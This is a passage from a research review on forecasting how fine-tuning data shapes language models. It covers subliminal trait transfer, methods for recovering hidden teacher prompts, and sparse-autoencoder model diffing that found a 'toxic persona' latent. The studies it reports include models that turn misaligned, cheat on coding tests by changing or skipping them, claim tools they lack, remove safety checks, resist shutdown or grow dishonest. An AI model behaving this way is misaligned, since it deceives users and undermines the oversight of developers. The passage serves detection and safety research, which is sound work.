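If adding a dataset's average makes the model less safe because of what the data teaches, subtracting it should make the model safer. But subtracting the average of the instructions on safety topics raised the unsafe rate to 46% at *α* = −1 and 48% at *α* = −2, slightly more than adding it did. The predicted harm for that dataset therefore probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from what the data teaches. Subtracting the Reagan data's average lowered mentions of Reagan, as expected if the effect comes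 from what the data teaches.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also reported their forecasts in a way that hides false alarms. They recorded a forecast as 0 when it differed from the original model's rate by less than a threshold, which varied by model and task. All four forecasts for ordinary data appear as 0, so readers can't tell how far the ordinary averages moved the model. They would need to know this to judge the forecasts for biased data.

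Every row in the biased datasets also came from a biased teacher, which helps explain why four rows of the Reagan data gave the same 17.6% forecast as 256 rows at *α* = 2. In a real dataset, perhaps one row in twenty would come from a biased teacher. The trace of the bias in the average would then be a twentieth as strong, while the effect of everything else would remain. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder and leave it for later work.

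In the four reported comparisons, the forecast took between 10% and 27% as long as fine-tuning. On one A100 chip, the panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. For Gemma 3 12B, it took 708 seconds, compared with 7,371. For datasets this small, though, a developer could take another half hour or so to train the model and find out what it does. The time saved would matter more for a large dataset, if a small sample of its rows were enough for the forecast.

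### What a blind test would need

In a blind test, the tester would choose *α*, the threshold, the test questions and the training recipe before any fine-tuning, and would include mixtures with different shares of biased rows. The tester should also add the averages of ordinary datasets in the same format to the model, and report the raw results. The forecast for the panda data would be informative if it were clearly higher than the forecast for other number lists.

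In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find 6,575 datasets suited to studying this problem. The datasets look like ordinary training data, but each produces one of eight unexpected behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. They have about 150 rows each, so training on one takes little compute. Ye and colleagues also cite a production example, a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out after deployment to have made the model more dishonest.

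Machine-learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets correctly predicted an induced behavior in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was correct in 86%. The effects of these datasets are evidently easier to predict from their text than those of number lists, and a method based on internal features would have to beat 86% to be worth adding. Ye and colleagues kept only datasets that produced their target behavior, so a test would also need some that don't. Otherwise, a forecaster could score well by always predicting harm.

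### Where the trace is

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, looked for a trace of the teacher's preference in the original model's activations. They ran the original model on 512 number lists from a teacher steered toward an animal and on 512 lists from the unbiased model, then subtracted the average activations. The difference had no visible relation to the animal's direction, and steering with it produced no coherent change in preferences. Because the unbiased lists are the model's own answers, this comparison is close to an average projection difference, so that score should fail on this data too.

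Hadley and Gultepe did find a trace in the gradients. The average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations lined up with the teacher's steering direction, clearly in Gemma 2B and more weakly in Llama 3.1 8B. The trace was too faint to interpret unless one already knew which directions to compare it with. When the teacher's preference came from a prompt, they found no trace in the activations or the gradients.

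Gradients can contain information that activations don't. For example, suppose the original model continues a list with 7 half the time and 8 half the time, while the cat-loving teacher writes 7 in 52% of cases. The model's activation when it reads a 7 is the same whoever wrote it, so averaging activations over the dataset reveals only a slightly different mix of digits, which has nothing to do with cats. The gradient measures how the activations would have to change to make the extra 7s more likely, and one such change is the one that made the teacher write them.

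More formally, suppose the teacher's activation is *h* + *v* where the original model's is *h*. For small *v*, the average direction that lowers the loss is approximately

−E[∇*L*] ≈ *Fv*.

The Fisher information matrix *F* describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each change in the activation. The projection of *Fv* onto *v*, *v*ᵀ*Fv*, can't be negative, so on average training either pushes the student toward *v* or doesn't move it along *v*. But *F* also stretches and rotates *v*, so the gradient may not resemble *v* closely.

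Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between cats and particular numbers is mostly an accident of the model's weights. When they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened a link based on meaning, such as cats having nine lives. Their account also explains why the effect usually requires the teacher and student to be the same model, since another model's weights would link cats to different numbers.

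These results are hard to reconcile with the panda forecast, which used activations on number lists. Wang, Xu and colleagues studied a larger model and added averages at all layers, so they may have found something that Hadley and Gultepe missed. Without the raw forecasts for ordinary number lists, it is at least as likely that the method forecast pandas correctly by luck.

An activation signal is more plausible for the short written answers. When Wang, Xu and colleagues used the model's output layer to convert its activations into word probabilities, "New York City" was more probable on the biased rows than on ordinary ones, and the gap grew later in the text. Words can have faint associations with a subject even after a filter has removed every mention of it. Activations should therefore help a forecaster when the model can recognize something in the text, even faintly, but help little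 when the trace consists only of the model's own quirks.

### When a student picks the trait up

A student may not learn every trait hidden in its data, so even perfect detection of a trait doesn't predict whether the student will learn it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) predicted which traits would transfer by measuring how the teacher's prompt shifted the original model's average activation, then steering the original model with that shift. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the strength of the steering effect had a correlation of 0.752 with the student's later preference. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer them. Steering also predicted a preference for peacocks, which students didn't show after two passes through the data but did after ten.

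This can serve as a forecast before training, but it requires the teacher's prompt, so it can't help with a dataset of unknown origin. It would suit a company that generates its own training data and wants to know whether the instructions it gave the teacher will leak into the student.

Blank and colleagues conclude that the student learns roughly the same vector that the prompt adds to the teacher. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed over half of the learned preference. Hadley and Gultepe found this only for steered teachers. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, because Blank and colleagues built their cat direction from the instruction to love cats, while Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests like "Tell me about cats". But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single vector directly on data from prompted teachers, and it failed to transmit the preference.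 It remains unsettled whether one direction is enough for prompted teachers.

Whether a trait transfers depends on the training recipe as well as the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a love of cats transferred best with LoRA at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while full fine-tuning transferred neither. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent could reach a similarly low loss without transferring the trait. Transfer needed an optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Without this scaling, a few weights with very large gradients outweigh the small, consistent push toward the teacher.

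How strongly a student shows its teacher's preference also depends on the prompt at test time. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on data from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student named wolves 50% of the time when they tested it with that prompt and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Most of the effect came from changes that LoRA made at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. When they trained with an empty system prompt, the effect vanished if they removed the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

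Labs can get very different outcomes from similar data. Hadley and Gultepe trained Llama 3.1 8B students on 30,000 examples from prompted teachers, and the students named the target animal almost every time. Hu and colleagues trained the same model on 10,000 examples with a different recipe and saw very little change. The dataset's average activation can't distinguish such runs, so a forecast that works for one recipe may fail for another.

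### Recovering the trait in words

Hu and colleagues use the model's loss instead of its average activations. Suppose a teacher with system prompt *s*\* wrote the dataset. If the original model reads the same questions *x* under another prompt *s*, its expected loss on the teacher's answers is

*L*(*s*) = constant + E[KL(*p*(· | *x*, *s*\*) ‖ *p*(· | *x*, *s*))].

The divergence can't be negative and is zero for the teacher's own prompt, so no other prompt can fit the data better. In principle, one could recover the hidden instruction by searching for the prompt with the lowest loss.

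There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the researchers' method, SALVE, starts with a soft prompt, a block of 128 vectors that replaces the system prompt's words and that gradient descent can adjust. Once the soft prompt fits the data, the researchers ask the model to repeat its system prompt in plain language. They sample many versions of each sentence and keep the ones that lower the loss most. On number lists from Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

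SALVE also works on some mixed data. When Hu and colleagues diluted the biased lists with unrelated ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same dilution as the student began to prefer it. SALVE was much less reliable for steered teachers. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but returned a more generic one that fit the data better.

They also tried preference data, selecting 25,000 of 740,000 real pairs to transmit sycophancy or misalignment without any obvious sign of either. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that revealed the trait. Some were odd, such as one for sycophancy that contained a promise to give only compliments and then a warning to the user about being very judgmental about carbs. Randomly chosen pairs, which serve as a check for false alarms, almost always produced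 generic prompts. The published tests of Manipulating Data Features lack this check. Still, in every dataset with a trait to find, researchers had put the trait there on purpose.

Even when SALVE's prediction about a student is wrong, it can correctly identify what the data could teach. It identified the animal even for Llama students that barely changed under the standard training recipe. Hu and colleagues then trained those students differently, either adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt or updating only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. The students learned the preference with either change, so whether they learned it depended on the recipe.

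A developer who has already trained on several datasets from one teacher can look for a hidden trait in the weights. Egan and colleagues reason that the teacher's trait should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the skills in each dataset should change them by different amounts. Their method, STIFLE, takes the average weight change, Δ̄, and multiplies it by the inverse of the matrix *S*, which describes how the changes vary across datasets:

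*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹Δ̄.

Suppose three fine-tunes move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along a trait direction and by 6, 3 and 3 along a skill direction. The average movement is larger along the skill direction, at 4 compared with 1 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 2 for the skill, so the resulting vector points almost entirely along the trait direction.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten kinds of data. They estimated the direction from nine fine-tunes and removed it from the tenth, which suppressed the animal preference with little effect on the task. When they pushed the weights far along the direction, the model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. The method doesn't require knowing the trait beforehand. It can't predict the result of the first fine-tune on a teacher's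 data, but a developer could use it as a warning before the next one.

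## Predicting which questions and facts a fine-tune will reach

A developer who knows that a dataset is harmful still has to find out where the harm will appear, and an overall misalignment rate helps little. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehavior across 8 open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared more than 200 fine-tuned models with their originals and found that many categories became riskier on average, while answers involving copyright became safer. Harm can also vary between individual questions. After training on insecure code, one Qwen model in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* averaged 80 out of 100 for harmlessness on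 a question about making a quick buck and 99 on one about a dinner party.

The original model's activations contain some information about where the effects of fine-tuning will spread. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used the similarity between values to predict which other values would shift when a model was trained toward one of them. Similarity between the model's activations as it applied the values predicted these shifts much better than similarity between written descriptions of the values. Part of the advantage may come from using examples of behavior, since a text-embedding model's predictions also improved a lot when it was given examples instead of descriptions.

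### Facts that a model can build on

The most careful forecasts of this kind concern facts, where answers are easy to check. A relation is a rule that pairs each subject with an answer, such as a place with its continent. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) asked when a model can learn a new relation by building on one it already knows. They assigned each continent a random animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on sentences about an imaginary novel in which, for example, the emblem of Italy shows the crab. The sentences never mentioned continents. They tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Italy and Paris would also answer "crab" for Munich, which wasn't in the training data.

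Generalization here means accuracy on such held-out subjects when the model must choose among the relation's animals, with a sentence template it hasn't seen. Every model learned its training subjects perfectly, so too little training can't explain a low score.

The forecast uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the original model's activation at the subject's name. Mehri and Schütze compress each activation to 16 numbers, *z*, by keeping the directions along which the activations vary most. The probe then computes a score for each answer,

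scores = *Wz* + *b*,

and picks the highest. Suppose two numbers are enough, *b* is zero, and the weights are (1, 0) for Europe and (−1, 1) for Asia. If *z* is (2, 1) for Paris, Europe scores 2 and Asia scores −1, so the probe answers Europe.

Pre-linearity is the probe's accuracy on subjects it wasn't fitted on, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Mehri and Schütze computed it using only the subjects they would fine-tune on, and fixed the probe's settings in advance. They chose the layer by cross-validation within those subjects, so the choice didn't depend on the fine-tune's results.

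A simplified case shows why a linear relation might be easier to build on. Suppose training changes only the weights that turn *z* into a score for "crab". One gradient step on Paris adds a multiple of Paris's activation to those weights, which changes the score for Munich by

*η*(1 − *p*) *z*_Paris · *z*_Munich,

where *η* is the step size and *p* is the probability that the model already gave to "crab" for Paris. If *z* is (2, 0) for Munich and (−2, 1) for Tokyo, the dot products with Paris are 4 and −3. Learning "crab" for Paris therefore raises its score for Munich and lowers it for Tokyo. If European places had nothing in common in their activations, the model would have to memorize each one. Real fine-tuning changes the activations as well, so this is only a rough picture.

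Mehri and Schütze tested 70 relations, such as a company's headquarters and a town's elevation, in 11 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, pre-linearity had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with generalization, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the model's recall of the original relation. A model can evidently recall a fact without being able to generalize from it, and the researchers call such facts inert, as opposed to active.

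They then checked simpler explanations with partial correlations, which measure the association that remains after removing what a control variable can predict. The correlations were 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for recall, and 0.70 to 0.82 after also controlling for the numbers of answers and training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. In one model they also replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, and the correlation hardly changed.

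The probe also predicted some of the models' mistakes. If a model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 wrong answers this way and divided the credit for each among the explanations that would have predicted it. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its subjects. The original model's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after the same shuffling. The probe therefore contains some information about individual subjects, though it leaves most mistakes unexplained.

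Mehri and Schütze controlled only for how often subjects appear in the pretraining text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that linear relations tend to form when subjects and answers often appear together in that text. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) compared frequency measures in OLMo 3 7B. Linearity had a correlation of only 0.14 with subject frequency, but 0.57 with answer frequency and 0.46 with how often the two appear together. The paper defined linearity by how well a linear formula reproduces the model's own answers, which isn't quite the same as pre-linearity. Still, frequent pairings could make a relation both linear and easy to build on, and the published controls don't rule this out.

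The probe and the fine-tune do nearly the same job. Both learn to sort the same subjects into the same groups, and renaming Europe "crab" doesn't affect the probe. Measuring pre-linearity is in effect a low-compute trial of the fine-tune. That is a good reason to trust it for this kind of task, but it requires knowing in advance which groups the model is supposed to learn.

Developers rarely know in advance which questions an unwanted change will affect. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text that associated joy with the color vermilion, a model also began to describe polluted water as vermilion. Such leaks were common when the model, before this training, gave the text's keyword (here, "vermilion") a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and rare when the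 probability was higher. Developers can make this forecast from the model's output probabilities, without its activations. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that updating one fact could turn correct answers into wrong ones up to five links away in a network of related facts.

### Questions that bring out misalignment

The simplified calculation for Paris and Munich also suggests a way to forecast misalignment. If every training example pushes the model the same way, their total effect on a test question is proportional to the dot product between the question's activation and the average training activation. Li and colleagues measured something close to this when they found that misalignment faded with distance from the training data. They tested 822 questions from real chatbot users, all of which a model could plausibly answer in an evil way.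 Before fine-tuning, distance was almost uncorrelated with evil answers (−0.07 on average), so the pattern came from the training.

A question's distance from the training data may partly reflect how open-ended the question is. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, more open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the training data, and such questions leave more room for a harmful answer. Insecure code showed no such tendency, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate, from each question's text alone, how much room the question left for a coherent misaligned answer. Questions with higher ratings had higher misalignment rates after fine-tuning. The same study found that misalignment spread more readily to questions that shared the training data's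 task, such as giving advice, than to questions that shared its subject, such as medicine. A useful test would be whether distance still predicts misalignment among questions with the same task and rating.

Distance also fails to predict how scores change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, and the scores for versions of the same question typically spanned 50 to 75 points out of 100. Distance had almost no correlation with these changes, and little with the effect of paraphrasing. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on the 822 questions did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but a developer can fit it only after training the model and grading its answers.

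*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also fits a predictor to graded answers, but it uses random directions rather than directions chosen to represent a trait. The researchers project the original model's activation for each question, *a*ᵢ, onto 150 random directions *d*ⱼ, square the results, and predict the question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning:

scoreᵢ ≈ *w*₀ + Σ *w*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)².

They choose the weights with Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty of *λ*Σ|*w*ⱼ| to the squared error. The penalty sets many weights to zero, which helps avoid fitting noise with 150 predictors and as few as 320 questions. Together, the random directions preserve some information about which questions are alike, though no single direction is meaningful.

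The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. The table gives results on questions left out of the fitting. The ranges cover activations taken from the question's last token and activations averaged over all its tokens. The errors are root mean squared errors on the 100-point scale.

| Training data and test questions | Variation explained | Error | Error when always predicting the mean |
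|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice; 1,414 general user questions | 39–44% | 19.7–20.6 | 26.5 |
| Financial advice; 320 questions about harm | 49–52% | 16.4–17.1 | 24.1 |
| Insecure code; 320 questions about harm | 22–38% | 18.6–20.8 | 24.0 |

The regression did better than all 200 versions fitted to shuffled scores, so its performance is clearly not just chance. But its error of 16 to 21 points is too large to tell whether any one question is safe.

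Some questions might draw harmful answers from almost any model, so the researchers also checked how well the behavior of the pretrained model, before it was trained as an assistant, predicts the outcome. Its scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 with those of the fine-tuned models on both large question sets, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the pretrained model's behavior does not. The comparison is rough, because the correlations cover more fine-tunes than the regression does. On a set of 24 standard questions, one of the assistant models from which fine-tuning started scored at least 97 on every question, so its scores could hardly distinguish the questions and would make a poor baseline there.

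### Using the forecasts

Pre-linearity can rank relations before any fine-tuning, although converting a score into an expected accuracy would require results from some completed runs. The Lasso regression needs graded answers from the same fine-tune it is predicting. It extends to held-out questions from that fine-tune, but not to new datasets. Its inputs describe only the test questions, so a regression fitted on one fine-tune would give the same forecasts for every other dataset, even though the actual scores vary with the training data. It can reduce the amount of testing, but in its present form developers can't use it to foresee problems before training.

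Both results are correlations. Mehri and Schütze assigned the animal names at random, which rules out an effect of the names, but they didn't test whether making a relation more linear improves generalization. The regression may work because activations reveal a question's subject or how open-ended it is.

Pre-linearity would be most useful to someone teaching a model new facts. Suppose a company wants a model to learn which sales office handles each town, and the offices' territories follow national borders. If the country is easy to read linearly from the activations for town names, a sample of towns may be enough training data. If it isn't, the training data should include every town, even if the model can name each town's country when asked.

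A safety tester can try questions in order of their distance from the training data, starting with the closest. Distance may also help after inoculation prompting, which can leave an unwanted behavior that certain prompts bring back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that brought the behavior back most strongly had activations closer to those of the inoculation context. Similarity between activations predicted how strongly a prompt would do this better than comparisons of the text alone.

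The regression is useful to a tester who has far more questions than the grading budget covers. The tester could grade a few hundred answers, fit the regression to those grades, and then grade the questions with the lowest predicted scores. If the regression were as accurate as reported for general user questions, and scores followed a bell curve, the lowest-ranked tenth would average about 30 points below the overall mean. The ranking is imprecise and will miss some failures, so the tester should also grade some questions at random and try several wordings of the important ones.

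Any of these measurements should come from the exact model the developer will fine-tune. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tune to different checkpoints from one pretraining run, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer.

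## Comparing the model before and after a fine-tune

Most of the forecasts described so far use only the original model and the data, so they can miss effects that depend on how the developer trains the model. After fine-tuning, the developer can compare the new model's activations with the original's. Researchers call this model diffing.

The fullest example is OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare GPT-4o with fine-tuned copies, whereas Bhalla and colleagues used one to compare chosen answers with rejected ones.

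### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, allowing 64 latents to be active at each token. They used activations from the base version of GPT-4o because they expected the features that matter for generalization to form during pretraining. They then kept the SAE fixed and applied it to the chat model before and after each fine-tune.

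They ran both models on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent *i*, they averaged its strength *f* over all tokens outside the system prompt and subtracted:

Δᵢ = mean *f*ᵢ(fine-tuned) − mean *f*ᵢ(original).

They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They then numbered the latents by average increase, so latent 10 had the tenth-largest increase.

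A latent's activation can rise without affecting behavior, so the researchers tested the top 1,000 candidates by steering. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They retested the 40 that caused the most misalignment at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and for each chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects. Steering the misaligned models away from these latents made their misaligned answers rarer. Other interventions can have similar effects. For example, Drake and Eberstadt roughly halved one Qwen2.5 model's misalignment by removing its misalignment direction.

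The 1,000 candidates were about 0.05% of the dictionary's 2.1 million latents. Steering with every latent would have taken far too much computing, so the procedure depends on the ranking and would miss a latent that strongly affects behavior but whose average activation barely changes.

### The toxic persona and the sarcastic ones

Wang and colleagues named latent 10 the toxic persona latent. They found that the pretraining texts that most strongly activated it were mainly quotations from morally questionable people, including a transcript of wartime airmen joking about the mansions they had shot at. In chat data, it was most active on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It was especially active on jailbreaks that assigned the model a character without morals. Its peak activation distinguished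 these prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with latent 10 and prompted it with an offer of one wish, it produced a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

The next three latents represent kinds of sarcasm. Latent 89 responds to long passages of sarcastic bad advice, latent 31 to sarcasm in reported speech, and latent 55 to sarcastic characters in fiction. Their directions are similar but not identical.

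Different latents led to different misbehavior. Steering GPT-4o with latent 10 made it recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, while steering with latent 31 did cause factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice activated latents 31 and 55, and fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice activated a latent for understatement. The models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd or satirical answers, as GPT-4o does when steered with latent 55. A developer might therefore look at which latents became more active to predict which kind of misbehavior to test for. The evidence is thin, because the comparison for latent 55 used one training run per dataset, and no fine-tuned model's mix of misbehavior matched that of any single latent.

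### Where latent 10 and the misalignment test disagree

Among the models trained on synthetic advice and code, latent 10 rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Activations from a single prompt accurately separated the two groups, although prompts designed to draw out misbehavior worked better than ordinary instructions. Cases where the latent and the behavioral test disagree are more interesting, because if the two always agreed, a developer could just run the test.

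| GPT-4o fine-tuned on | Latent 10 | Main misalignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice or insecure code | Large rise | Misaligned |
| Correct advice or secure code | Lower than in any misaligned model | 0% |
| Mixtures with 5% bad code or health advice | Substantial rise | 0% |
| Code that cheats on its tests | Moderate rise | 0% |
| Insecure code, then correct health advice | Falls but stays above its original level | 0.5% |
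| Code and answers written by people | Little change | Raised, mostly in incoherent models |

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping each dataset at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but latent 10 had already risen at 5%, which they present as a possible early warning. The sarcasm latents were less useful for finding bad data.

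A simpler behavioral test might also have given some warning. When the researchers measured a wider range of misbehavior, the rate of vulnerabilities in the model's own code rose first as the share of insecure code in the training data grew. A developer who checked the model's code for vulnerabilities could have noticed a problem before it spread to other subjects. The paper doesn't show whether this test would have caught the 5% mixture, so latent 10 may still have been more sensitive.

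In the cheating experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 coding answers that passed their tests dishonestly, such as by changing or skipping them. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the intended task. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but latent 10 was more active than in a model trained on honest code. The cheating model was also more likely to claim it had used tools it didn't have, remove safety checks, and make up facts about events after its training data ended. A developer who investigated the raised latent would have found these problems, which the main test missed.

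Misalignment scores can also rise without much activity in latent 10, as they did in the models trained on human-written data. In the ordinary GPT-4o, most of these higher scores came from models that gave garbled answers, and Wang and colleagues think the cause is probably different from that of emergent misalignment. They also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before this training, it already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of those recommended suicide to users who had asked about ordinary problems. Training it on harmless human-written data raised the misalignment rate to as much as three times the original while the answers stayed coherent, and a monitor that watched only latent 10 would probably have missed the change.

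### What the researchers knew beforehand

Wang and colleagues ranked the latents using models they already knew to be misaligned. They call their audit relatively straightforward, partly because the fine-tunes were short and narrow, so a misaligned persona was likely to be among the largest changes in the model. In ordinary post-training, a developer might make many changes at once without knowing which to worry about.

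To see how much the ranking depended on knowing the problem, the researchers repeated it with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset in place of the 44 test prompts, again measuring how much each latent's activation rose. The toxic persona latent came 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Four of the other six latents in the final ten were in the top 1,000.

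Someone who read descriptions of the top 100 latents might therefore have noticed the toxic persona before any test for misalignment existed. But the researchers averaged the ranking over nine harmful datasets, which would make anything the datasets had in common stand out, and a developer usually has only one dataset. They also tested steering only with a known behavior to measure, and they say they don't know what would happen without one.

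Once someone has found the toxic persona latent, it can be used to forecast before training. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with latent 10 and measured how this changed its loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. If adding the direction makes the training answers more likely, training has a reason to move the model that way. For a small amount of steering *c* along the latent's direction *d*, the change in loss is approximately

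*L*(*h* + *cd*) − *L*(*h*) ≈ *c* *d* · *g*,

where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation *h*. The fall in loss is therefore proportional to −*d* · *g*, the same score that Kowal and colleagues reached when they simplified Concept Influence.

Averaged over 6,000 prompts, the change in loss identified incorrect datasets with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91. Guessing would score about 0.65 if the test covered all the datasets, because the baseline for this measure is the share of incorrect datasets, which outnumber correct ones by about two to one. The task was also to predict whether the advice was wrong, which a language model could often judge by reading it. A harder test would use datasets of wrong answers that differ in how much misalignment they cause.

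### The assistant latent and other ways of ranking

The first version of the analysis looked only at latents that rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 that fell most. Latent −1, which responds to clear explanations and practical advice in web text, fell the most. In conversations, it is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. The researcher, Tom Dupré la Tour, thinks it represents the model's normal assistant persona.

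Restoring latent −1 by steering brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models while incoherence stayed below 1%. This worked better than restoring any other latent. Many of the other latents that helped were also related to answering questions or giving advice. But removing these latents from the original model often caused little misalignment. OpenAI describes them as protective, unlike the toxic persona latent, which can push a model toward or away from misalignment. A fall in the assistant latents could therefore leave a model vulnerable without being enough to cause harm.

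A larger problem is that the latents that change most may not be the ones that cause the behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the change in activation with an estimate of each latent's effect on a particular answer. Let *a* be the activation at a token, *ā* the average activation over many prompts, *d* the latent's direction and *g* the gradient of the answer's loss. If the projection of *a* onto *d* were set to its average value, the loss would change by approximately

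−(*g* · *d*)((*a* − *ā*) · *d*).

The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the latent, and the second measures how unusually active the latent is. Suppose one latent is 10 units above its average and its *g* · *d* is −0.01, which gives a score of 0.1. Another is only 2 units above its average, but its *g* · *d* is −0.5, which gives a score of 1. The second latent contributes ten times as much to the answer, although the first would rank higher by activation.

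The researchers sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts from one misaligned model. They calculated the scores for both answers in each pair and subtracted one from the other, which removes much of what the two answers have in common. The top 100 latents by this method included more that could cause or suppress misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. The researchers expect ranking by change in activation to do even worse after a broader fine-tune, which would change many more features for unrelated reasons.

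They also studied a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. To their surprise, the same latent ranked first for this behavior and for misalignment. It responds to angry political writing, and steering with it produces inflammatory answers. A developer could monitor this latent as a general warning sign, but a rise in its activation wouldn't show which of the two problems to expect.

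Attribution can't give the first warning of a new problem, because it requires examples of the bad behavior. It is a better way to choose which latents to monitor in later runs.

### The same search in four open models

OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's weights, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, from August 2026, applied a similar method to four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of its answers misaligned. They then compared these models with others trained on good advice about the same subjects. This comparison was stricter than one with the original model because it should cancel out changes caused by the subject or by drift.

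Even so, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had nothing to do with alignment, and instead reflected things like conversation structure or particular tokens. The relevant changes resembled those in GPT-4o, with increases in features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and decreases in features for refusal and for being an assistant. The researchers read the feature descriptions and chose 126 promising features across the four models. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, a harmful jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning.

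A feature's rank by change in activation did not correlate with how strongly it could steer a model toward misalignment. Choosing features by their meaning helped much more. As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with features drawn at random from the same top 200. At the best steering strength, the average random feature made at most 0.2% of answers misaligned, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features.

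This is good evidence that persona features contribute to emergent misalignment in several model families, but it is less encouraging for automatic monitoring. An alarm based on the size of the change would mostly flag irrelevant features, so someone would have to interpret them. Even among the features that looked suspicious, four out of five didn't cause misalignment. Choosing features with sinister descriptions could also miss a harmful change in a feature whose description sounds ordinary. The study looked for features that cause misalignment in models already known to be misaligned, and it didn't test whether those features could identify other misaligned models.

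### Whether another autoencoder would contain latent 10

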